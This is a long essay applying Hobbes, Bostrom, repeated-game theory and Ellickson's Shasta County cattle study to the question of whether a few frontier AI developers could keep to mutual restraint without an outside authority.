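# Informal order without a sovereign: what close-knit groups show about frontier AI developers

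## Hobbes's argument for a sovereign and the reply from small groups

Informal order is a stable pattern of restraint and dispute settlement that rests mainly on norms. A norm is a rule of conduct that people enforce among themselves, without the state, through approval, disapproval and retaliation. Most people already live with a good deal of this order. Colleagues return favours, neighbours keep the noise down, and hardly anyone sues. Lawyers, economists and historians have studied groups that went much further and settled quarrels over cattle, whales, cargoes and diamonds with little or no help from courts.

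This subject is relevant to artificial intelligence because only a few companies build the most capable systems. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind make the strongest publicly available models, and several Chinese developers are some months behind. Any of these developers might accept a slower pace if it could trust the others to keep to it. The calls to slow down in September 2026 made it a practical question whether rivals can restrain one another or need an authority with the power to compel them.

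The classic argument that order requires a sovereign comes from the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who published *Leviathan* in 1651, after nearly a decade of civil war.

### Hobbes's steps

Hobbes starts from the claim that people are roughly equal in ability. In the chapter *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, he grants that some people are stronger or cleverer than others, but thinks the differences matter very little, because the weakest can still kill the strongest by a secret plot or by joining with others. This equality gives people roughly equal hopes of getting what they want, so when two of them want the same thing and cannot both have it, they become enemies.

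Distrust follows, because anyone who plants, builds or owns something worth having can expect others to come and take it, and the taker then faces the same danger from the next person. Hobbes concludes that the most reasonable protection is "anticipation", which means mastering other people by force or trickery until nobody left is strong enough to be a threat. This step does not require everyone to be aggressive. Some people enjoy conquest for its own sake, and those who would gladly live within modest bounds cannot survive for long on defence alone while such rivals keep growing, so they have to expand too. This part of the argument applies best to other settings because it derives attack from fear, and even a peaceable person can conclude from fear that they should attack.

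The result is war, by which Hobbes means a period when everyone knows that others are ready to fight, whether or not anyone is fighting. He compares it to foul weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a single shower. Nobody farms, builds or trades, since nobody can count on keeping the proceeds, and life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short".

Hobbes argues in *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts* that people cannot simply promise to stop. If two people each promise to do something later, and no power stands over them both, whoever performs first "does but betray himself to his enemy", because nothing assures him that the other will follow. Hobbes therefore writes in *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth* that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". His remedy is for everyone to hand over their power to one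 person or assembly, on condition that everyone else does the same. That person or assembly is the sovereign, which has enough force to make everyone keep the rules.

Hobbes also considers whether a small alliance could take the place of a sovereign, and rejects the idea. He argues that when numbers are small, a small addition to one side is enough to win, which encourages an attack. By this reasoning, the small number of frontier AI developers makes matters worse and should not be reassuring.

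Modern writers often restate this argument as a game, the prisoner's dilemma. Taylor (1987), in his introduction to *The Possibility of Cooperation*, gives the standard form. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Let *y* be the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, *x* the payoff to each when both cooperate, *w* the payoff to each when both defect, and *z* the payoff for cooperating with a defector, where *y* > *x* > *w* > *z*. Defecting gives a higher payoff whether the other player cooperates (*y* > *x*) or defects (*w* > *z*), so both defect and get *w*, although both would have preferred *x*. Promising beforehand to cooperate doesn't change this, because the payoffs are the same when the time comes to keep the promise.

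Taylor, a political theorist and a critic of Hobbes's conclusion, accepts that logic but disputes how often real situations have those payoffs. In an Assurance game, each player likes mutual cooperation best and defects only for fear that the other will. Whether AI developers are in a similar position depends a good deal on what the people running the companies believe. If they believe that racing would ruin the winner along with everyone else, they are in something like an Assurance game, and reliable information about one another might be most of what they need. They are in the prisoner's dilemma if they think that winning alone is the best outcome.

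Hobbes never claimed that the whole world had once been at war in his sense. His examples of such a war include kings, who have no power above them and watch each other like gladiators, with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies in each other's kingdoms. But he adds that this hostility does not bring the misery that individuals would suffer, because kings protect their subjects' industry. So by his own account, some parties without a common power live in an armed standoff that most people can bear.

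### Dangerous technology and the case for control

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) examines how a new technology could make such a standoff unbearable. He pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white or grey, and a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

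In the semi-anarchic condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing terrible things, and there is no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake. The actors have the usual range of human motives. Many act in their own interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario, in which powerful actors can do enormous damage and have reason to do it, is the closest to Hobbes's argument. In his Cold War example, both superpowers had nuclear forces by the mid-1960s that could survive a surprise attack, especially submarines, so neither stood to gain much by striking first. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whoever struck first might have survived fairly intact, and mutual fear could have pushed both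 sides towards war, as in what Hobbes calls anticipation. Bostrom lists artificial intelligence, along with biological weapons and swarms of killer drones, among the technologies that might one day create the same incentives.

Another of his examples is arguably closer to how AI companies describe their situation. Suppose the leaders of the Manhattan Project had calculated a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and had known that ten more years of study would settle the question. They would have wanted everyone to wait, but they would also have feared that Hitler would not, and Bostrom thinks they might have gone ahead. Nobody in this example wants a catastrophe. A company that fears its own next model, but fears a rival's model more, is in much the same position.

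Bostrom writes that effective global governance would make the solution to "safe first strike" trivial, because it could prohibit all states from using the technology destructively and carry out inspections. He has little faith in looser arrangements. One actor's caution may not help if others continue, and international agreements take years to negotiate, while controls might be needed soon after a danger becomes obvious, or even before. He says that, as far as the hypothesis alone goes, a single superpower would also suffice if it were dominant enough to impose a scheme on everyone else.

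Bostrom does not recommend it, though. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, warns that a captured world government might never allow an alternative, and does not judge whether the benefits would outweigh the risks. Anyone who argues for concentrating control over AI on security grounds has to go further and claim that advanced AI rewards whoever moves first, that one controller would be less dangerous than several rivals, and that nothing short of a sovereign could restrain the rivals in time. Evidence about small groups can test only the last of these premises.

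### The reply

Some groups do seem to have kept order without a sovereign. In *Anarchy and community*, the opening chapter of *Community, Anarchy and Liberty*, Taylor (1982) asks whether people can do without the state, and judges this by whether they can keep persons and property secure. In *Social order without the state*, he holds that order always takes some use of threats, and he rejects many anarchists' hope that a better upbringing would remove the problem of security. He concludes in the *Epilogue* that anarchy is viable to the extent that people's relations are those of community.

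He defines a community as people who share beliefs and values, deal with each other directly and in many areas of life, and help one another without always tracking exactly who owes what. They can punish effectively with gossip, ridicule and shaming because each of them depends on the others' good opinion in many ways.

Two examples in his 1987 introduction show how much this matters. Members of one Swiss alpine village have shared mountain pastures for more than five hundred years without ruining them, by keeping outsiders off and strictly regulating their own use. The International Whaling Commission, which seventeen countries set up after the Second World War, had no enforcement powers. Its members often could not agree on the quotas that biologists recommended, and did not always keep to the limits they did agree on, while hunters brought the blue whale close to extinction. The comparison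 is rough, since a village inside a larger polity is not really a stateless society, but it suggests that a small number of parties is not enough by itself. The seventeen governments were far fewer than the members of many villages, but they had little of what Taylor calls community.

Taylor admits that communities must be small and that Hobbes's problem returns in relations between communities, and both points weaken the reply. Punishing a cheat is also a chore that benefits everyone, so each member would rather leave it to somebody else. A norm that depends on punishment therefore works only where people have somehow solved the problem of getting members to punish cheats.

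Hobbes himself provides some of the best material for the reply. In *Of Other Laws of Nature* he answers an imagined opponent, known to scholars as the Foole, who thinks it reasonable to break a covenant whenever he benefits from doing so. Hobbes disagrees because of the damage to the breaker's reputation. Where there is no common power, nobody can survive without confederates. A man who breaks his covenant, and so declares that he thinks it reasonable to do so, can join an alliance only if its members misjudge him, and he cannot sensibly stake his life on other people's mistakes. Hobbes limits the point to cases where the other side has already performed or where some power can compel performance. The first of those cases requires no sovereign, only partners who notice a breach and remember it.

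The Foole has a stronger case, however, in a breach that brings so large a benefit that the man who commits it can ignore both the reproaches and the power of everyone else. Hobbes's example is seizing a throne by rebellion. He answers that nobody can reasonably expect such an attempt to succeed, and that success would teach others to do the same to the new ruler. The first point depends on the odds of success, and the second assumes that others will still be able to strike back. If a developer came to expect that a single advance would put it permanently out of its rivals' reach, neither point would give it much reason to hold back.

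### Who does the enforcing

Much of the vocabulary for discussing such groups comes from *Order Without Law* (1991), a study by Yale law professor Robert Ellickson of how ranchers and farmers in Shasta County, California, settle disputes. According to a review by Caplan (1992), Ellickson found that most people fall back on common-sense norms because learning and using the law is so burdensome.

Ellickson distinguishes five sources of control over a person's behaviour. Suppose two AI companies agree to warn each other about dangerous behaviour in their models, and a manager at one of them is tempted to withhold a finding. The manager's conscience may prevent this, which is control by the self. If it doesn't, the other company may find out and stop sharing its own warnings, which is second-party enforcement, or punishment by the wronged party. Other companies and researchers may criticise the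 offender or refuse to work with it, which is control by the group. An organisation with written rules, such as an industry association, may suspend the company's membership, and the state may fine it. Ellickson counts the group, organisations and the state as third-party enforcers because none of them was wronged. Informal order relies mainly on enforcement by the wronged party and the group.

He expects such control to work in a close-knit group, whose members can all credibly sanction one another and have good information about one another's conduct. This definition is less demanding than Taylor's definition of community. Members need not share values or even like each other, so commercial rivals could in principle qualify.

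One good counterexample refutes Hobbes's claim, taken literally, that there is no peace without a common power. It would not by itself refute the case for concentrating control over AI, which requires only that these companies, at these stakes, cannot restrain each other. The reply from small groups therefore succeeds only if the historical cases meet four further conditions. Members must have faced a real temptation to break the rule. As Taylor points out, if keeping it was in each member's interest anyway, there was no problem to solve. Members must have done the enforcing themselves, rather than settling in private because a court could step in. Whatever made their enforcement work, such as quick news of who had cheated, must have some counterpart among frontier developers. The restraint must also have covered harms to outsiders, because most of the people an AI disaster would hurt do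 not work for AI companies.

The order needs to have held at least sometimes in the Foole's stronger case, when a member stood to gain so much that the others could no longer punish him. It need not have been perfect, since states also fail to prevent plenty of crime. A long record of neighbours dealing sensibly with petty cheating would not show whether it held in the stronger case.

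## Game theory: when repeated dealing can sustain restraint

Hobbes's answer to the Foole relies on people noticing a breach and acting on it later. Game theorists have worked out how much the future must matter, and how much people must know about one another, for that answer to hold.

Game-theoretic accounts of restraint usually start from the prisoner's dilemma, which Taylor sets out. Its name comes from a story, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, about two robbers in separate cells. A prosecutor gives each a reason to confess, although both would get lighter sentences if both stayed silent than if both confessed.

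Staying silent counts as cooperating and confessing as defecting. In place of Taylor's *y*, *x*, *w* and *z*, most writers use letters that stand for words: *T* (temptation) for defecting against a cooperator, *R* (reward) for mutual cooperation, *P* (punishment) for mutual defection and *S* (the sucker's payoff) for cooperating alone. These numbers keep the required order, *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*:

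| Payoff to the first player | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | *R* = 3 | *S* = 0 |
| First player defects | *T* = 5 | *P* = 1 |

If two AI developers agreed on a slower pace, cooperating would mean keeping to that pace, and defecting would mean quietly training faster. If they play only once, both defect and each gets a payoff of 1.

### How much the future has to matter

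In repeated play, the same parties expect to deal with each other again and can respond later to what the other does now. The simplest response is permanent retaliation, in which a player cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever.

Whether this threat works depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the next round is worth to a player compared with this one. It reflects both impatience and the chance that there will be no next round. If a player values next year's payoff at 95 per cent of this year's, and thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of still being in business, δ is 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76.

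Suppose the other player uses permanent retaliation. Someone who always cooperates gets *R* in every round, and since each round counts for δ times the one before, the total is *R* + δ*R* + δ²*R* and so on, which adds up to *R*/(1 − δ). Someone who defects gets *T* once and *P* in every later round, for a total of *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

*R*/(1 − δ) ≥ *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ).

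Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With the numbers in the table, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. At that point cooperating and defecting are both worth 6 in total. At a discount factor of 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14, while at 0.3 defecting is slightly better. The threshold is not very demanding. If the players discount the future only because the game might stop, a discount factor of 0.5 means an even chance of stopping after each round, so the game lasts two rounds on average.

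Wolitzky (2022) states the condition more generally in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey of this research: the one-off gain from defecting must be no larger than δ/(1 − δ) times the loss in each later round. When the gain is larger, players must therefore value later rounds more. If *T* were 50 instead of 5, the threshold would be about 0.96.

The threat is also credible in a limited sense. Once one player has defected, each expects the other to defect in every later round, and the best reply to a defector is to defect, so neither needs a sovereign to make them retaliate. But the argument assumes that neither player knows which round will be the last.

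Researchers have looked for rules less harsh than permanent retaliation. In the early 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play the repeated game against each other. The winner was tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It won again in a second tournament with 63 entrants. Axelrod argued that it succeeded because it never defected first, retaliated promptly, forgave afterwards and was easy to understand. But researchers held several more tournaments in 2004 and 2005, and in the one that most closely replicated Axelrod's, tit for tat finished fourteenth of fifty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A strategy's success depends on which other strategies it meets, so these tournaments are weak evidence for any particular rule of conduct.

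### What the folk theorem does and does not establish

Retaliation can sustain other patterns besides full cooperation. The folk theorem, early versions of which several theorists developed in the 1970s, describes these patterns. If self-interested players are patient enough and all see everything the others do, and a technical condition holds, they can sustain any feasible set of average payoffs that gives each player more than the minimum the others could force on that player. In the example above, that minimum is 1.

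The folk theorem is a serious answer to Hobbes because it shows that even entirely selfish people can keep agreements without a sovereign to enforce them. But it establishes only that such order is possible. Permanent defection by everyone is also stable, at every discount factor, and so are arrangements in which the players cooperate in half the rounds, or a tenth of them. The theorem gives no reason to expect one outcome rather than another. Wolitzky mentions a name for this gap, the "missing choreographer" problem. Somebody or something has to get all the players to expect the same pattern.

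*The Evolution of Cooperation* (1981) gives a more hopeful account of how a good pattern might begin. It uses a biological model and the results of a computer tournament to show how cooperation based on reciprocity can start in an asocial world and resist invasion once established. The argument establishes only what can happen under the chosen assumptions.

A stable order doesn't have to be a good one. *Social norms, cooperation and inequality* includes an example with a king and serfs, who meet in random pairs. If both people in a pair cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets nothing. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator loses 3. Under the norm, serfs cooperate with everyone and the king always defects. If anyone breaks the norm, everyone defects from then on.

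With one king and three serfs, the king gets 4 points in every round and a serf averages a third of a point. A serf who refused the king would save 3 points at once, but the serfs would then stop cooperating with one another, and the small gains from those dealings would be lost. That threat makes it worthwhile for every serf to submit at discount factors of 0.9 or more.

A norm can also benefit every member of the group while harming everyone else, as when companies cooperate to keep prices high.

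### When each side would rather cooperate

The lack of a choreographer matters most in the assurance game, also called the stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. In the encyclopedia's example, a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3, and waiting for a stag alone is worth 0. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, the payoff from cooperating together (*R*, here 4) is greater than the payoff from abandoning a cooperating partner (*T*, here 3), so neither hunter wants to abandon a partner who is sure to stay.

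It is therefore stable for both hunters to hunt stag, but also for both to hunt hare. A hunter who is 75 per cent confident that the other will stay does equally well either way, and a less confident one should hunt hare. If a single deserter lets the stag escape, larger groups need more confidence in each member. Suppose each of four hunters thinks each of the others is 90 per cent likely to stay. If those chances are independent, the chance that all three others stay is only 73 per cent, which is below the 75 per cent threshold, so everyone hunts hare even though they all want the stag.

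One way to reach mutual restraint is for one player to show restraint first, where the other can see it. The other player's best reply is to follow in an assurance game, but to take advantage in a prisoner's dilemma played once. If AI developers were in an assurance game, a company that slowed down in a way its rivals could check might lead them to slow down too, at least if each was confident that the others would. If they were in a prisoner's dilemma with no prospect of later retaliation, the company would fall behind.

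Repetition can turn the prisoner's dilemma into something like an assurance game. Suppose the players face the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, with a discount factor of 0.75, and each chooses between permanent retaliation and always defecting. Two retaliators get 12 each over the whole game because they always cooperate with each other. A player who always defects gets 8 against a retaliator. A player who is sure the other will start by cooperating therefore prefers to cooperate too.

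A player who is not sure which rule the opponent will use faces the hunter's problem. If the two rules are equally likely, permanent retaliation is the better choice only when the discount factor is above 0.6. Between 0.5 and 0.6, cooperation would be stable once established, but a doubtful player would not risk starting it. The sucker's payoff does not affect the threshold of 0.5, but if cooperating alone gave a payoff of −5 instead of 0, the threshold of 0.6 would rise to 0.8. A developer's fear of being the only one to slow down could therefore prevent an agreement that all the developers would have kept.

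### From pairs to communities

All this assumes that the same two parties keep meeting. Traders in a large market may never meet the same partner twice, so a trader who is cheated may have no chance to retaliate. Any punishment must then come from someone else, which is called third-party enforcement.

*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) extended the theory to people who change partners. One of its two main results is that a community can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if everyone carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and the community revises these labels systematically. A trader then needs to know only whether a stranger is in good standing, not the stranger's whole history.

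In Kandori's other result, a community sustains cooperation without labels, even though its members know only what has happened to them personally. Everyone starts by cooperating, and anyone who meets a defector defects against all later partners, so defection spreads. In a population of a thousand paired at random, a single defector would lead more than half to defect after about ten rounds. The original defector eventually suffers along with everyone else, so a patient person who foresees this does not defect.

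Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, showed that this contagious punishment can work even among people who cannot recognise their opponents. It does not require excessive patience and can survive a few mistakes. In one version, everyone sees an occasional signal to start cooperating again.

Wolitzky thinks these results are probably too optimistic. He and Takuo Sugaya studied a population in which each person has a small, fixed chance of being someone who always defects. If nobody can recognise anybody and the population is large enough, cooperation almost disappears, however patient the others are. A large population already contains some defectors, so an ordinary member can defect without making things noticeably worse.

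When any two people meet only rarely, being able to recognise partners is not enough to sustain cooperation. Each person learns how only one other person behaved at each meeting, so checking on everyone takes too long for punishment to deter. If partners also gossip, telling each other what they think of everyone else, information can accumulate quickly enough to support cooperation again.

Frontier AI developers have much less need of contagion because they are few, know who their rivals are, and compete with the same ones year after year. They are more like the small groups that Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe in *Sustaining Cooperation*, where the threat of exclusion or punishment is powerful because members can accurately observe one another's behaviour. Accurate observation matters more than the number of members. Wolitzky points out that if everyone sees everything, the discount factor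 that permanent retaliation requires does not depend on the size of the group. By this reasoning, small numbers help mainly because they make it easier to find out who did what.

Dealing with each other in many areas of life may also help less than Taylor suggests. Wolitzky describes a result by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston about firms that meet in several markets. The extra contact makes no difference if the markets are identical, their profits add up, and everyone sees every move. This is because a firm that can be punished in all the markets can also cheat in all of them at once. To help, extra contact has to do something more, such as spreading news or linking a tempting deal to others where there is little to gain by cheating.

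### Who bears the cost of punishing

*The Evolution of Norms* reserves the term "social norm" for rules that include punishment by third parties. A merchant who boycotts a cheat, for example, gives up profitable business because of somebody else's loss, so everyone would rather leave the punishing to others. Taylor raised this difficulty, which is known as the second-order problem.

Models of community enforcement solve the problem by making punishment benefit the punisher, or at least do them no harm. Duffy and Ochs (2008), in *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, explain how labels can do this. Someone everyone knows to be a cheat expects no cooperation and so has no reason to cooperate. Refusing to trust that person is therefore prudent. A community can also withdraw good standing from anyone who keeps dealing with a cheat, so that breaking the boycott loses a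 merchant more business than it brings in.

It is harder to make contagion work this way. Duffy and Ochs observe that someone who has just been cheated may prefer to accept the loss. If few others have started to defect, continued cooperation might preserve a valuable norm that retaliation would help to destroy. But if victims reason like this, cheats have nothing to fear. Ellison's solution is to soften the punishment so that it still deters cheating but victims are willing to spread it.

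Two parties on their own have a related difficulty, because permanent retaliation gives each of them 1 per round when they could get 3. Both would therefore gain by forgiving the breach and starting again, but a party that expects to be forgiven has less reason to cooperate in the first place. Companies that depend on each other's business or cooperation might well find it hard to keep retaliating, and carrying out a threat to end all cooperation on AI safety would also hurt the company that made it.

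### Punishment when nobody has cheated

In these models, cooperation is harder to sustain when people can't tell cheating from bad luck. Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2024), in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, consider a very large community in which a joint project can fail even when both partners do their best. Everyone can see a new partner's record of successes and failures, but not who caused the failures. By assumption, two partners never settle for a worse outcome when a better one would be stable. Under these conditions, the best arrangement is a tolerant form of contagion, in which a failure only sometimes turns the people involved into defectors.

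If one project in nine fails through bad luck, community enforcement breaks down completely when the extra gain from defecting is at least half of what cooperation adds over mutual defection. With the payoffs 5, 3 and 1, the extra gain equals the whole benefit of cooperation, and in this model any bad luck makes cooperation impossible. Fixed partnerships lose less as noise or temptation rises, because defection doesn't spread to innocent third parties. Fudenberg and Wolitzky conclude that community enforcement is better suited to dealings with low stakes. Their random pairings describe a few large companies poorly, but the result counts against relying on the disapproval of a wide professional community when cheating would bring large gains.

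Small groups have trouble with noise as well. In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, Green and Porter (1984) studied a cartel whose members agree to hold back production to keep prices up. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others produce, so a low price could mean that somebody has cheated or just that customers are buying less.

The firms deal with this by agreeing on a trigger price. When the market price falls below it, they all go back to ordinary competition for a fixed period and then resume the cartel. A firm that overproduces earns more profit today but makes it more likely that the price will fall below the trigger. If the firms have chosen the terms well, this risk is just enough to deter them from overproducing.

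In equilibrium no firm ever cheats, and every firm can work this out, so when the price drops they all know that weak demand is the cause. They punish anyway, because if they excused these drops, no firm would have a reason to hold back. In one illustration, a trade association publishes prices weekly, and in each normal week the price has a 2.5 per cent chance of falling below the trigger. A price war then breaks out about once a year and lasts ten weeks. Green and Porter chose figures close to Porter's estimates for the American rail freight industry in the 1880s.

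This complicates the evidence from real groups, because an outburst of retaliation doesn't prove that anybody broke the rules and may be part of how an order survives. AI developers would face the same ambiguity if they could see only one another's products. A rival's sudden improvement might come from secretly breaking an agreed limit on training, or from a good idea. Unlike the firms in the model, developers might be able to inspect each other or single out a suspect, which would reduce the need to punish everyone.

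The models suggest several conditions to look for in real groups:

- Members expect to keep dealing with each other, and value that future enough to give up what they could gain by cheating now.
- They can discover a breach, identify who committed it and distinguish it from bad luck.
- Somebody is both able and willing to punish, even at some cost.
- Members agree on what the rule is, and are confident enough in the others to start keeping it.

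## Ranchers and whalers: interviews, court reports and logbooks

Models can show which conditions would sustain restraint, but not whether any real group has met them. The best-known attempts to find out are Ellickson's studies of ranchers in Shasta County and of whalers in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. He interviewed the ranchers, but had to reconstruct the whalers' customs from court reports, seamen's journals and Herman Melville's novel *Moby-Dick*. Critics have since argued that law played a larger role among the ranchers than he found, and that the whalers' customs were less settled.

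### A parable about straying cattle

The first study began as a test of an economic argument. In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase imagined a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbour's crops. Suppose one more steer would earn the rancher $50 and destroy $30 worth of crops. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, he pays the $30, keeps the steer and is still $20 better off. If it doesn't, the farmer would offer up to $30 to have the steer removed, and the rancher would turn the offer down. The rancher keeps the steer under either rule, and would give it up under either rule if the figures were reversed. So as long as bargaining costs nothing, the law affects who pays for the damage but not how many cattle the rancher keeps.

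In Coase's parable, neighbours know their legal rights and start bargaining from those rights. Coase knew that real bargaining takes time and money, but some scholars assumed that real neighbours would do much the same. Ellickson (1986), in *Of Coase and Cattle*, went to Shasta County to test this assumption.

The county suited the test because its law varies from place to place. In open range, an owner whose cattle wander onto unfenced land generally owes nothing for the damage, even if he was careless, while in closed range he has to pay even if he was careful. California adopted the open-range rule in 1850, when it had many cattle and few farms, but by 1915 it had switched to the closed-range rule in almost all areas outside six northern counties. Since 1945 Shasta's elected Board of Supervisors has been able to close particular areas. In 1973 it closed 56 square miles around the hamlet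 of Round Mountain, and in 1982 it rejected a petition to close an adjoining 96 square miles around Oak Run. Ellickson could therefore compare neighbours on either side of a legal boundary and ask what had changed after the 1973 closure.

Ellickson conducted 73 interviews, most of them in the summer of 1982. Twenty-eight were with local landowners: 11 ranchers, 4 farmers and 13 owners of "ranchettes", small plots mostly bought in recent years by retirees and people from the cities. Fifty were with specialists such as judges, lawyers, insurance adjusters and county officials, and a few people counted as both. He used no standard questionnaire and did not choose people at random. He looked for those who had owned cattle, suffered from strays or joined the political fights, and he thinks his landowners were older, richer and longer settled than most. He checked their stories against each other,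 court files and aerial photographs from 1973 and 1980. His approach is good for learning how a custom works but not for estimating what share of people obey it, because cooperative people were more likely to talk to him.

### How neighbours dealt with strays

Ellickson asked 25 landowners whether they lived in open or closed range, and 21 knew, but few knew much more than that. Most believed that cattle owners "have the rights" in open range and their victims have them in closed range. But even in open range, an owner was liable if his animals broke through a fence that met the legal standard or if he deliberately drove them onto someone's land. Lawyers and insurance adjusters knew some of the rules even less well than the landowners did, and the adjusters paid little attention to the kind of range when they settled claims.

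Ellickson found no case in which the kind of range affected how neighbours settled a dispute over strays. Nearly everyone accepted that an owner is responsible for his animals. One rancher compared free grazing to sitting down uninvited to a dinner that someone's wife had cooked. People who found stray cattle telephoned the owner, who was supposed to fetch them promptly, apologise and thank the caller. In return, the victim was supposed to put up with minor damage. Ranchers often fed a neighbour's stray for weeks or months, at a cost of perhaps $10 to $100, without asking to be repaid.

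People could be this patient because they kept rough mental accounts of who owed whom. They dealt with each other over water, fences, controlled burns and the volunteer fire department, and most expected to go on doing so for years. A farmer who had lost some grass to a rancher's cattle might owe the same rancher a favour over water, and neither would mind as long as the overall account roughly balanced. Larry Brennan, a ranchette owner, lost six or seven tons of hay, worth $300 to $500, to another man's cattle. He turned down an offer of replacement hay, partly because he thought he should have fenced his own and partly because he preferred to have the other man in his debt. Contact in many areas of life therefore gave people more ways to settle what they owed each other, which it does not do for the identical markets in Bernheim and Whinston's model.

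When someone let their account run too far into debt, the mildest response was gossip. One resident said he had deliberately spread a story about a rude cattleman and got an apology. If gossip failed, the victim might threaten to kill the stray animals or drive them somewhere very inconvenient for their owner. Six landowners volunteered that they had threatened to kill animals, and Ellickson learned of two people who had shot stray cattle, which is a crime in California. One rancher told a law enforcement official that he wanted to castrate a bull that kept trespassing. The official replied that he "would have deaf ears", and the rancher said he then castrated the bull.

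Complaints to county officials came next, then informal claims for money, and lawsuits last. In most years nobody in the county sued over straying livestock. An adjuster for the company that insured most of the ranchers could not remember any rancher making a claim for this kind of damage in twenty years.

Coase was right that changing the law would leave fences and herds much the same, but Ellickson concludes that Coase's parable gets the reason backwards. The law made little difference because using it was expensive and neighbours had a cheaper way to settle disputes. He allows one exception. Ranchers were more reluctant to let their herds roam in closed range because they feared having to pay for collisions between cars and cattle there.

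The ordinary cases are limited evidence against Hobbes. The stakes were usually low and the parties met constantly, and the models predict that restraint is easiest under those conditions. The order also depended partly on fear of violence against animals, and on officials who overlooked that violence. Large companies could hardly expect officials to be as tolerant if they damaged each other's property.

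### Caton's Folly and Frank Ellis

Neighbours had more trouble with people who did not care what others thought of them. At Round Mountain in the early 1970s, a few "traditionalist" cattlemen let their herds roam unfenced mountain forest every summer. In the summer of 1973, cattle got into John Woodbury's alfalfa field more than a dozen times. He said he telephoned John Caton, the area's member of the Board of Supervisors, each time. Seventy-two people signed a petition to close the range, and Caton voted with the majority to grant it. Angry ranchers named the area "Caton's Folly". Over the next decade, Caton persuaded the Board to reject every petition to close more of the nearby foothills.

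Frank Ellis (Ellickson changed the names of private individuals) arrived in about 1973 and built up the largest ranching business in those foothills. By 1981 his men were running two to three thousand cattle loose in an area where almost every other rancher used fences. They drove the herds across other people's land and let them graze there. The cattle that ate Brennan's hay were his. At least eight ranchette owners built fences at their own expense to keep his animals out. Gossip had no effect on him, so residents reported him to the county Cattlemen's Association, hoping he would care about the opinion of other big ranchers, but he didn't. According to one resident, some people began stealing his cattle.

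Doug Heinz, who had a twenty-acre ranchette, seized three of Ellis's animals that had broken through his fence and kept them for three months. When Ellis refused to pay for their feed, Heinz sued him for $750. Ellis then sued Heinz for more than $11,000, accusing him of shooting two cows, which Heinz denied. Ellis's insurance company eventually paid Heinz $400, including his lawyer's fees.

Heinz also started the petition to close the range around Oak Run. He and his allies collected 42 signatures, while their opponents collected 146 on one counterpetition and 24 on another. Caton told Ellis he would support the closure unless Ellis built three miles of fence along a dangerous stretch of road. Ellis grudgingly built it in time for the February 1982 hearing, and the Board unanimously rejected the petition. By then beef prices had fallen and the banks had begun to repossess Ellis's cattle.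 He left the county in May, after ordering his men to destroy the new fence.

Ellis matters more to the argument with Hobbes than all the polite telephone calls do. He had more land and cattle than the people he wronged, and little need for their good opinion. Their own sanctions cost him some animals but did not change how he ran his business. A public official got him to put up the fence by threatening to change the law, and his creditors ended the problem. The official's threat also stopped working as soon as Ellis had no future in the county. A single case cannot show how often norms fail against such a person, but the models predict this kind of failure when someone gains a lot from defecting and does not expect to stay.

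### Was it order without law?

Ellickson's interviewees described people like Ellis and Heinz as "bad apples" and "odd ducks" who did not understand how things worked locally. In *Beastly Neighbors*, a review of *Order Without Law*, the anthropologist Barbara Yngvesson objects that Ellickson took the cattlemen's word for this. She reads the fights over closing the range as how residents settled whose way of life would prevail. Ranchers had long-standing ties to county officials, and most ranchette owners were newcomers with few allies. She therefore doubts that ranchers and ranchette owners formed one close-knit group, because Ellickson's own account requires members of such a group to share informal power widely.

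She offers other explanations for the lack of lawsuits. Courts often treat quarrels between neighbours as "garbage" cases and dismiss them or send them to mediation, and filing a suit could cost more than the lost grass was worth. Officials discouraged victims from pressing claims by telling them about cattlemen's rights in open range. Not everyone avoided the courts. Bob Moquet, one of the traditionalists, and his brother repeatedly brought small claims against motorists who had killed their cattle.

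The 1986 article answers part of this objection. About half of the landowners whom Ellickson quoted on why they did not press claims had land in closed range, where the law favoured the victim, so their tolerance of strays is hard to attribute to open-range law. His book also allows for "feedback loops" through which law and norms influence each other. But neither point addresses the inequality Yngvesson describes. A newcomer might put up with strays out of neighbourliness, or because cattlemen usually won.

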